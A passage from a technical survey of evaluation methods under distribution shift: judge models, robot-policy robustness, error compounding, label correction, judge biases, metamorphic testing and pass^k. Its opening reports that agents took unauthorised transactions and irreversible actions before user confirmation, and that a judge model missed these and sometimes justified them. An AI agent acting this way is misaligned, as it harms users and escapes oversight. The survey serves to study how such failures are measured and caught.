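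Ye and colleagues call this kind of judging "trajectory-opaque", which is misleading because the judge could read every step. The missing evidence does not seem to explain the missed violations either. When they added the complete service logs, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations and one more robustness failure, and it raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. It had both the rule and the action that broke it, but it did not apply the rule reliably and sometimes justified the agent's violations. The missed violations included unauthorised transactions and irreversible actions taken before the user confirmed them. A short program that compares each call with the rule would catch such cases, so a tester should use a judge only for criteria that nobody can write as a rule.

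The percentages count only violations the audit found, and both methods may have missed others. Human reviewers who did not know which method had flagged a case agreed with the audit on all 12 disputed safety violations and 13 of the 15 robustness failures. A stronger judge than Gemini 3 Flash might do better, since that model ranked only ninth of the 14 models run as agents on the same tests.

A judge can also appear to detect faults it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that did not affect the reply. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged the same runs without the faults corrects for this. For such faults, the difference between the two rates was 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was instructed to assess only the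 reply, and 1.00 when it was instructed to check each step.

Natural mistakes in long runs are much harder to find than planted ones. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in each run. The highest success rates were 26.8% on software-engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs.

### Changing the world during the run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests 17 policies for a simulated robot arm on eight tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. It applies 22 shifts before an episode starts, such as tilting the camera or moving an object, and 20 interventions during the episode. In these interventions, the object may move as the gripper approaches it, the camera image may freeze, or the robot may drop what it is carrying.

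The goal and the success test stay the same throughout. Reviewers watched recordings over six rounds to check that each shifted task was still possible. The table gives success rates for six of the policies.

| Policy | No shift | Shift before the episode | Intervention during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
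| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

All 17 policies got worse, losing 25.1 to 41.8 points under shifts before the episode and 16.7 to 32.5 points (26.5 on average) under interventions during it. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 under ordinary conditions but less often under either kind of change.

A shift present from the start tests generalisation, since the policy has to act in an unfamiliar scene. A mid-episode intervention also tests recovery, since the policy has to abandon a movement that was right when it began and continue from a position that its training may never have included. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the container was in a new place from the start, but only 29.2% when the container moved after the robot had picked up the object. Moving the camera had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success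 when the view was new from the start and 60.8% when it changed partway through, after the policy had used the normal view for part of the episode.

Success also depends on the type of setback. OpenVLA-OFT completed the task 93.3% of the time when the gripper stayed open on the first attempt to grasp an object, but only 18.3% of the time when it lost the object on the way to the container. The corresponding rates for π0.5 were 87.6% and 65.3%. The difference may be because a failed grasp leaves the object roughly where the policy would normally pick it up, while a drop leaves it somewhere new.

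The researchers also tried three ways of helping five policies after an intervention. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered average success by 17 to 41 points. Returning the robot to its pose before the intervention lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 32 points and changed the other four policies' success by less than 3. Pausing the robot raised success for those four by 19 to 28 points, almost to their normal rates, which suggests they still had the skills they needed. It is unclear why pausing helped so much even when the target object had moved.

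Rewording the instruction made little difference to most policies, but this doesn't show that they understood it. Some policies made almost the same movements when an instruction was replaced with meaningless tokens. A policy that ignores its instructions is perfectly robust to paraphrase, and a success test that stays the same when the instruction changes cannot detect this.

Five policies each scored at least 69.6% when either the fit between object and container was tighter or the object's colour was different, but only 9% to 13% when both changes were combined. A policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never the others would score 12.5%, so a tester should confirm that the other seven tasks were still possible before attributing the drop to the policies.

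### How small losses compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, it gets all $N$ steps right with probability $p^N$. For 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

A shift that costs one point per step therefore costs about 23 points on the whole task. Solving $p^H = s$ gives the task length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

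$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps when the accuracy per step is $p = 0.99$, and after about 34 steps when $p = 0.98$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can complete.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that an error does not affect the risk on the next step, and that the agent never corrects an error. Real agents violate all of these assumptions. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Suppose the chance of an error is 3% after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. About 4.8% of steps are then wrong in the long run. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 0.8% of 100-step runs would be free of errors. With clustered errors, $0.97^{100}$,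 or 4.8%, of runs are free of errors, and the remaining runs contain more errors each.

Success on long tasks can be above or below the rate predicted by compounding the success rate on short ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 episodes. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts $0.758^4 \approx 33\%$ on tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the predicted $0.763^4 \approx 34\%$.

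Averaging across models can produce a gap like this even if every model follows the formula exactly. Suppose one model always succeeds on short tasks and another succeeds half the time, so their average is 75%. On tasks four times as long, they score 100% and 6%, an average of 53%, but applying the formula to the 75% average gives $0.75^4$, or 32%. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect, so a pooled success rate is a poor basis for estimating $p$.

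Recovery changes the calculation most. Suppose that an agent on the right track goes wrong with probability $q$ at each step, that an agent on the wrong track gets back with probability $r$, and that a run succeeds if it ends on the right track. The probability of success after $N$ steps is

$$S_N = \frac{r}{q+r} + \frac{q}{q+r}(1-q-r)^N$$

With $r = 0$ this is $(1-q)^N$, the original formula with $p = 1-q$. With $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, success after 100 steps is 91%, compared with 37% when $r = 0$. A shift that doubles $q$ lowers it to 83%, while one that leaves $q$ alone but cuts $r$ to 0.01 lowers it to 57%. An agent can therefore lose much more from getting worse at recovery than from making twice as many mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar three-state model and also finds that survival in long runs depends mainly on the recovery rate.

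In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents often recovered without noticing their own errors, because feedback from the environment exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed more of their errors but lacked such feedback and tended to stay stuck. A shift that makes error messages less informative could therefore greatly reduce task success even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

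An agent cannot recover from some errors, such as deleting the only copy of an experiment, so $r$ is zero for these errors. If the risk of such an error is the same at every step, the chance of finishing a run without one falls as $p^N$, however good the agent is at correcting its other mistakes.

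## Grading text with a judge model

A test under distribution shift can produce thousands of texts to grade, such as summaries of court rulings, so testers usually have a judge model grade most of them. They use a smaller number of human grades to find out how often the judge is wrong.

The running example is a system tuned to summarise employment rulings for the general public. A tester wants to know how well it summarises patent rulings.

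### Writing the rubric

The judge needs a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the summaries it could consist of four yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the summary say correctly who won?
2. Does every name, date and sum of money match the ruling?
3. Does it give the main reason for the decision?
4. Could a reader without legal training follow it?

The judge accepts a summary only if all four answers are yes. The tester should check that the questions still make sense after the shift. For example, a patent ruling can uphold some claims and strike out others, so the first question may need rewording.

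Many rubrics use a scale instead. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had judges score medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Judges seem to apply scales less consistently than yes-or-no grades. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a tool from RAND that makes altered copies of texts and checks whether a judge gives them the expected grades. Across the tests, four judges did so 63% to 79% of the time on a safety benchmark with yes-or-no grades, but only 37% to 53% of the time on student essays scored from 1 to 6. The comparison slightly favours yes-or-no grades, because a score that is one point off on the scale counts as wrong. On essays written to fit each grade, GPT-4o was off by only 0.23 points on average.

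Yes-or-no grades also make the judge's errors easier to measure. They require two error rates, while a six-point scale requires a six-by-six table showing how often the judge gives each of the six grades to texts that deserve a given grade.

### Correcting the score

To measure those two rates, people grade a random sample of summaries from each condition without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of acceptable summaries that the judge accepts. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unacceptable summaries that it rejects.

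Let $\theta$ be the true share of acceptable summaries. The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of these, and it wrongly accepts a share $1 - q_0$ of the rest, so its raw score is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_0 + q_1 - 1) + (1 - q_0)$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge. It is 0 if the judge accepts good and bad texts equally often, in which case the raw score carries no information about $\theta$.

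For a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, $J$ is 0.6. If 80% of the employment summaries and 50% of the patent summaries are acceptable, the raw scores are

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

The true loss is 30 points, but the raw loss is 18. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the raw loss is $J$ times the true loss. The correction recovers both true values, since $(0.78 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.80$ and $(0.60 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.50$.

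This correction requires the judge's accuracy on good and bad outputs separately, not just its overall accuracy. Dev and colleagues had judges grade 32 edited records of agents' actions, half of which broke the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded 26 correctly, but Claude accepted 15 of the 16 good records and caught 11 of the 16 bad ones, while Gemini accepted 12 and caught 14. At those rates, a system whose outputs are acceptable 90% of the time would score about 88% with Claude as the judge and 69% with Gemini.

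### How many human labels it takes

The corrected score is uncertain for two reasons. The judge has graded only a sample of outputs, and its error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the two in the approximate variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable outputs in the human-labelled sample. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and make a small adjustment to the centre of the interval.

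With 1,000 patent summaries graded by the judge and 200 labelled ones, half of them acceptable, the corrected score is 50%, give or take 10 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would produce a narrower but incorrect interval of 60%, give or take 3 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of summaries, the corrected score's margin would fall only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

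The labelled sample has to be random. If the tester labelled 100 patent summaries that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, without reweighting the two groups, the judge's estimated sensitivity would be about 86% instead of 90%, and its estimated specificity about 78% instead of 70%.

Human labels alone may be better than a corrected judge. If people graded 200 random summaries, their estimate of the share that is acceptable would be accurate to within about 7 points, compared with the 10 points above. When half the outputs are acceptable and the judge's two rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that both rates must be above about 85% for the judge to help, even if it can grade any number of outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval,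 an easier benchmark for the judge.

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to reduce the sampling error. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{lab}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled outputs that people accepted, $p_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's raw score on those outputs, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is its raw score on the others. The method chooses $\lambda$ to make the variance small. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate is little more than the average human grade. In the patent example, this would bring the margin down to about 6 points.

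### Reusing labels after a shift

A judge saves more work if the tester can label one sample and reuse it for later systems and conditions. Lee and colleagues show that the old labels, if there are enough of them, still give an unbiased estimate when a shift changes only the share of acceptable outputs. The correction depends only on how the judge treats acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and such a shift leaves that unchanged. This is why the employment labels gave the right answer for patents above.

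Prediction-powered inference does not have this property. In its basic form, where $\lambda = 1$, it corrects the judge's score by adding the human score minus the judge's score on the labelled sample. On employment summaries that difference is $80 - 78 = 2$ points. Adding it to the judge's 60% for patents gives 62%, but the true score is 50%.

But a judge that knows less about patents than about employment may miss more errors. If its specificity falls to 0.5 on patent summaries, its raw score there is

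$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Correcting this with the employment labels gives $(0.70 - 0.3)/0.6 \approx 0.67$, so the tester would report a loss of 13 points instead of 30. Correcting it with patent labels gives $(0.70 - 0.5)/0.4 = 0.50$, the correct value.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the new rates minus the old ones, the corrected score is off by

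$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

For the patent summaries this is $0.5 \times 0.2/0.6$, or 17 points. Fiedler's result is consistent with that of Lee and colleagues, who list the assumption of constant error rates among their limitations. The two papers differ mainly on how often testers can rely on that assumption.

Unlabelled outputs can't show whether the judge has become less accurate on the new data. A raw score of 70% on patents could come from an unchanged judge if 67% of the summaries are acceptable, or from a weaker judge if 50% are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a similar result for judges that report how confident they are that an answer is correct. They describe two cases in which all the old data and all the unlabelled new data are identical, but 25% of the new answers are correct in one case and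 75% in the other. Any method has to give the same confidence in both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one of them.

In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, which mostly used small judges, a few labels from the new task helped more than a correction carried over from another task. A standard correction made the judges' confidence scores worse in 34% of transfers between tasks. Fitting the same correction to 16 labels from the new task made them worse in only 12%. Sixteen labels are far too few to measure specificity, though. If eight of the texts were bad, the estimate could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

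### The MMLU-Pro case

Fiedler tested the correction on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

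| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction with labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

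In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw scores put Qwen well ahead. Correcting them with shared labels more than doubled the error. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so even a correction with Gemma's own labels gave an interval too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemma.

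PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the confidence interval narrowly excluded the true value. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those by chance.

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts. The judge had instructions to reject faulty reasoning, but under the answer key, a model that chooses the right option for a bad reason is still correct. The measured sensitivity could therefore be too low. The raw scores would still be unreliable estimates of accuracy, but the mismatch shows that people and the judge need to grade by the same criteria.

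Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, $\Delta J$, as a warning sign. For biology the warning was clear. For mathematics the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, but the correction with shared labels still gave a confident wrong answer. Sensitivity and specificity can also change in opposite directions and leave $J$ unchanged. If sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.7 while specificity rose from 0.7 to 0.9, $\Delta J$ would be zero, but correcting with the old labels would turn a true rate of 50% into an estimate of 17%. Something similar happened in engineering, where $\Delta J$ was not statistically significant but the judge's specificity was 64% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen. The correction with shared labels gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. It is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

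Fiedler's figures also show that a shift in subject can change the judge's error rates even when the model being graded stays the same. Gemma's true accuracy was 73.8% in mathematics and 76.6% in biology. The judge's sensitivity for Gemma's answers fell from 89% in mathematics to 75% in biology, and its specificity fell from 51% to 35%. Using the mathematics labels to correct the judge's scores in both subjects gives estimated accuracies of about 72% and 53%. The estimates fall by 19 points from mathematics to biology, although true accuracy rose by almost 3.

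A judge can also become less accurate when it grades a newer system. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them and still graded the older answers fairly well. So a tester who replaces the system being tested should measure the judge's error rates again, even if the questions and the judge have not changed.

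### Length, order and authorship

A shift can change a judge's error rates because judges have several known biases. If a judge favours long texts and patent summaries are longer than employment summaries, it will accept more bad summaries after a shift from employment to patents. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long texts, correcting each group's score, and combining the corrected scores.

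Tests for length bias need a control. Dev and colleagues rewrote texts to be longer or shorter without changing the content. On the student essays, judges gave the expected score to 42.5% of the longer versions and 47.5% of the shorter ones, but to only 37.5% of exact copies, so length can't explain the low rates. On the FORTRESS safety benchmark, the rates were 65% for longer versions, 72.5% for shorter ones and 83% for copies, so rewriting may have mattered there. Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes, such as extra blank lines, affect judges' scores more than paraphrasing does. This was true on two of the three benchmarks where they compared them, but the reverse was true on FORTRESS. Most of these tests used only about ten texts, so none of the differences is reliable.

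A judge that compares two texts side by side may favour the one in a particular position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes position flips, cases where swapping the two texts changes the verdict, among its measures of a judge's reliability. A tester can present each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same, or avoid the problem by having the judge grade one text at a time.

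Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models did this, with or without a rubric. Showing the judges the models' names made the effect slightly smaller.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the favouritism judges seemed to show towards their own answers in earlier studies had another cause. A model that gets a question wrong is often a poor judge of that question, and may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To account for this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's and compared the votes. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning,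 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. The preference was no longer statistically significant in about half of the experiments they repeated, but it did not always disappear. On general requests, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

The medical study had no such control. A model that has learned a false medical claim will write it in its answer and then fail to flag it when judging, which would raise the answer's rank even without a preference for its own work. The distinction makes little difference to a tester, because the judge's specificity is too low for that model's mistakes either way. Roytburg and colleagues' explanation may be worse for tests under shift, because if judges fail on questions they cannot answer themselves, a shift to harder questions will lower their specificity for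 every system.

Choosing a different model from the same developer may not prevent favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges that grade related models' outputs but never their own, and cites earlier evidence of favouritism within model families even when the judge has a rubric. A judge from a family outside the comparison is safer. A panel helps only to the extent that its judges make different mistakes. In Dev and colleagues' test on records of agents' actions, the best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, as often as the two best single judges.

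### Planting errors

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but a random sample of texts may contain few examples of any one kind of error. The tester can create more by adding errors to good texts. Dev and colleagues' tool rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric. On FORTRESS, the judges graded only half of these rewritten responses correctly on average.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted smaller errors in the work of research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. A language model edited one step or passage to introduce a specific fault, such as leaving out evidence, and kept everything else the same. Two people then checked that the fault was in the edited version and not in the original. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

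The best results were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in the use of tools and 47.5% for faults in the final report. Judges often didn't lower a report's score after someone had damaged it. A tie counted as a failure, and a judge that gives most reports 4 out of 5 will produce many ties, so the results below 50% don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. The figures also don't measure specificity, since a report with one small fault may still be acceptable. The strongest models in the test included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer judges may do better.

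Judges found more of the faults when they graded a single step or passage instead of the whole work. GPT-5.4's success rate on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. In ordinary use nobody knows where the fault is, so the judge would have to grade every passage. Grading this way takes more computation and can miss problems that only the whole text reveals, such as a report that drifts from the question.

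With a rubric, every judge tested did better on the final reports, one of them by 33.7 points. The effect was mixed on the records of the agents' reasoning, where Qwen3-32B found 34.3% of the faults in single steps without a rubric and 21.4% with one. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that weaker judges struggle to keep several criteria apart while reading a long record.

The most useful test under shift compares how often the judge catches the same kinds of error in both conditions. The tester could swap the winner, change a date or remove the main reason in 50 employment summaries and 50 patent summaries. If the judge catches 40 of the altered employment summaries and 25 of the altered patent summaries, its specificity has probably fallen, and old labels are no longer safe to use. The tester should not use planted errors to estimate the specificity needed for the correction, because the system's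 own errors will be of different kinds and may be harder to spot.

### When people disagree or are out of their depth

The correction treats human grades as the truth. If two people often disagree about the same summary, the tester should first find out why. They may be reading the rubric differently, for example if one counts a rounded sum of money as a mismatch. A clearer rule and a practice round can fix that. The two people who checked the planted errors for *Time to REFLECT* practiced on separate examples and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each person accepted half of the items, 0.86 would mean that they agreed on 93% of them.

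Other disagreements are about taste or values, and discussion may only hide them. For example, whether someone without legal training could follow a summary depends on the reader. Lee and colleagues note that the target may then have to be the spread of human opinion, not a single correct grade. The simplest way to report this spread is as a range. If two graders both accept 90 of 200 summaries, both reject 70 and split on 40, the share of acceptable summaries is between 45% and 65%, depending on how the disputed ones are counted. A loss of less than 20 percentage points may therefore reflect the choice of graders.

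Agreement between two people doesn't show that their labels are correct if both miss the same errors, which is most likely after a shift into a subject they don't know. Suppose half of the patent summaries are acceptable, and graders who know nothing about patents accept all of these and one in five of the bad ones. They will accept 60% in total. Even a perfect correction of the judge against their labels will give 60% instead of the true 50%, because the correction can only estimate what these graders would have said.

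The obvious remedy is to pay patent lawyers to label the patent summaries, even if other people label the rest. Where specialists are too scarce, the tester can use questions with a known answer that the graders and the judge do not see, as Fiedler did with the multiple-choice key. The tester can also measure the human graders in the same way as the judge, by mixing in summaries in which a specialist has planted errors. If the graders accept one in five of these and every sound summary, their specificity is 0.8 and their sensitivity is 1. The same formula then corrects their 60%:

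$$\frac{0.60 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 1 - 1} = 0.50$$

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the system's own.

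## Measuring consistency across repeated runs and reworded inputs

Every scoring method described so far needs an oracle to recognise acceptable outputs. Without one, a tester can still run a system several times, or give it inputs that mean the same thing, and compare the outputs. This measures behavioural consistency, which is how similarly the system behaves across these runs, whether or not it is right.

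### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule stating how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. Three computer scientists, Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposed testing programs with such rules in 1998, according to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*. For a system $f$ and inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the rule has the form

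$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

If the inputs are related in the first way, the outputs must be related in the second.

| System | Change to the input | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Program that squares a number | $x$ becomes $-x$ | The result is the same |
| Model that answers questions about a passage | Extra spaces between words | The answer is the same |
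| Agent that books meetings | "Tomorrow" becomes tomorrow's date | The calendar ends up the same |

The agent's relation follows Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, where the comparison is between end states, so the agent is free to take different steps.

A system can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. A faulty squaring program that always returns zero passes the first test in the table, and a model that ignores the passage may pass the second. Testers can catch some of these systems with relations that require the output to differ. For example, adding "not" to a statement should usually change whether the system judges it true.

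*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a metamorphic test into four steps. The tester chooses a source input, applies the change to produce a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. The source input needs no label.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example with GPT-4o. The source input was a sentence stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, with a question about which features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only the sentence and to answer "unknown" if it could not find the answer there. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but when the researchers added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque", which violated the relation. The first answer was correct, because the sentence mentions nothing that glaciers form,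 but the test alone could not show which answer was wrong.

### Half a million tests

The largest study of this kind is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025). They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate the sentiment of a text, and identify how two people or things are related. Each of the 561,267 tests compared the output for a source input with the output for one or more follow-up inputs.

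The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations, from almost zero to 80%.

Some of these violations were false alarms. The researchers read more than 900 of them, about three from every combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% to be real faults. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Because this sample gave rare kinds of violation as much weight as common ones, the share of real faults among all the violations may differ from 62%.

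Most false alarms came from altering the input too much or too little. One tool for adding spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are true.

A shift can also change the false-alarm rate, so the tester should check a sample of violations by hand in each condition. Suppose violations rise from 18% of tests on familiar inputs to 24% on unfamiliar ones, while the share of violations that are real falls from 62% to 45%. Real faults then occur in about 11% of tests in both conditions, and the rise in violations comes from false alarms rather than from the system becoming less consistent.

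Random variation is another possible cause. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 tests that had failed in an initial run, for a total of ten runs each. Of these tests, 28% failed every time and 62% failed at least six times. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern, but this seems optimistic, since the other 38% failed in five runs or fewer. They also did not repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would probably have failed on another attempt. To attribute failures to the rewording, a tester should also repeat the unchanged input, as in the repeat-run control for programs.

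The datasets happened to have labels, which show how many errors the relations missed. The output for the source input was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation was violated in just over a quarter of those. Some of the 37% were not real errors, because the labels for how people or things are related allow only one answer where several can be true. But the relations flagged only about a fifth of the wrong outputs when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers. In the cases they missed, the model usually made a similar mistake on both versions of the input. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in tests for invented facts, which miss any false claim that a model repeats however the tester words the question.

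### Deciding whether two texts agree

Testers can compare two labels by checking whether they are identical. Two free-text answers can mean the same thing but share almost no words, so testers need another rule to compare them. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) lists several rules for different kinds of output.

Counting shared words is the simplest way to check whether two outputs agree, and the most error-prone. "The court ordered the employer to pay £4,000" and "The court ordered the employee to pay £4,000" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "The employer owes £4,000, the judges ruled" agrees with the first sentence but shares fewer words with it.

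An embedding model converts each text to a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The tester computes the cosine of the angle between two lists and compares it with a threshold. Cho and colleagues counted two outputs as equivalent if their similarity was at least 0.8 and as different if it was at most 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 would therefore fail both a test that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting trial data, and a tester with other kinds of text would have to choose new ones. Two texts can also get similar embeddings despite a small but important difference, such as "employer" in place of "employee".

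Entailment is stricter. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts agree fully if each entails the other. "The employer must pay £4,000" entails "The employer must pay compensation", but not the reverse, because the second omits the sum. Testers usually have to rely on a language model to judge entailment, and it makes mistakes. Requiring entailment both ways is also too strict for long texts, because two good summaries of a ruling rarely include the same details. For these, the tester can extract and compare only the facts that matter, such as the winner, the date and any sums of money.

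A judge model can apply a looser standard, such as whether a reader would act the same way on both texts. None of this is necessary for code, because the tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

Whichever rule the tester uses becomes part of the oracle, so the tester should measure the rule's error rates in both conditions, just as they would for a judge model.

### Success on every run

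If the tester does have an oracle, repeated runs can also show how reliably the system succeeds. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, suits a user who can pick out the good attempt. A company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised needs it to succeed every time, so the appropriate measure is pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. Gupta traces pass^k to τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

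The estimate works like the one for pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, there are $\binom{c}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ runs that all succeeded, out of $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick any $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, this is $56/120$, or about 47%. Pass@3 for the same runs is 100%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 51%. Estimates made this way are too high on average, for the same reason that the simple formula for pass@k gives estimates that are too low.

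The two measures can differ widely. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 operations-research tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once, but only 14 of them all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one all three times.

Pass^k, like Robust Pass, magnifies the effect of a shift. If the success rate on each attempt falls from 90% to 80%, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts falls from 59% to 33%. A report should therefore always state $k$ and the ordinary success rate.

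### The Princeton reliability study

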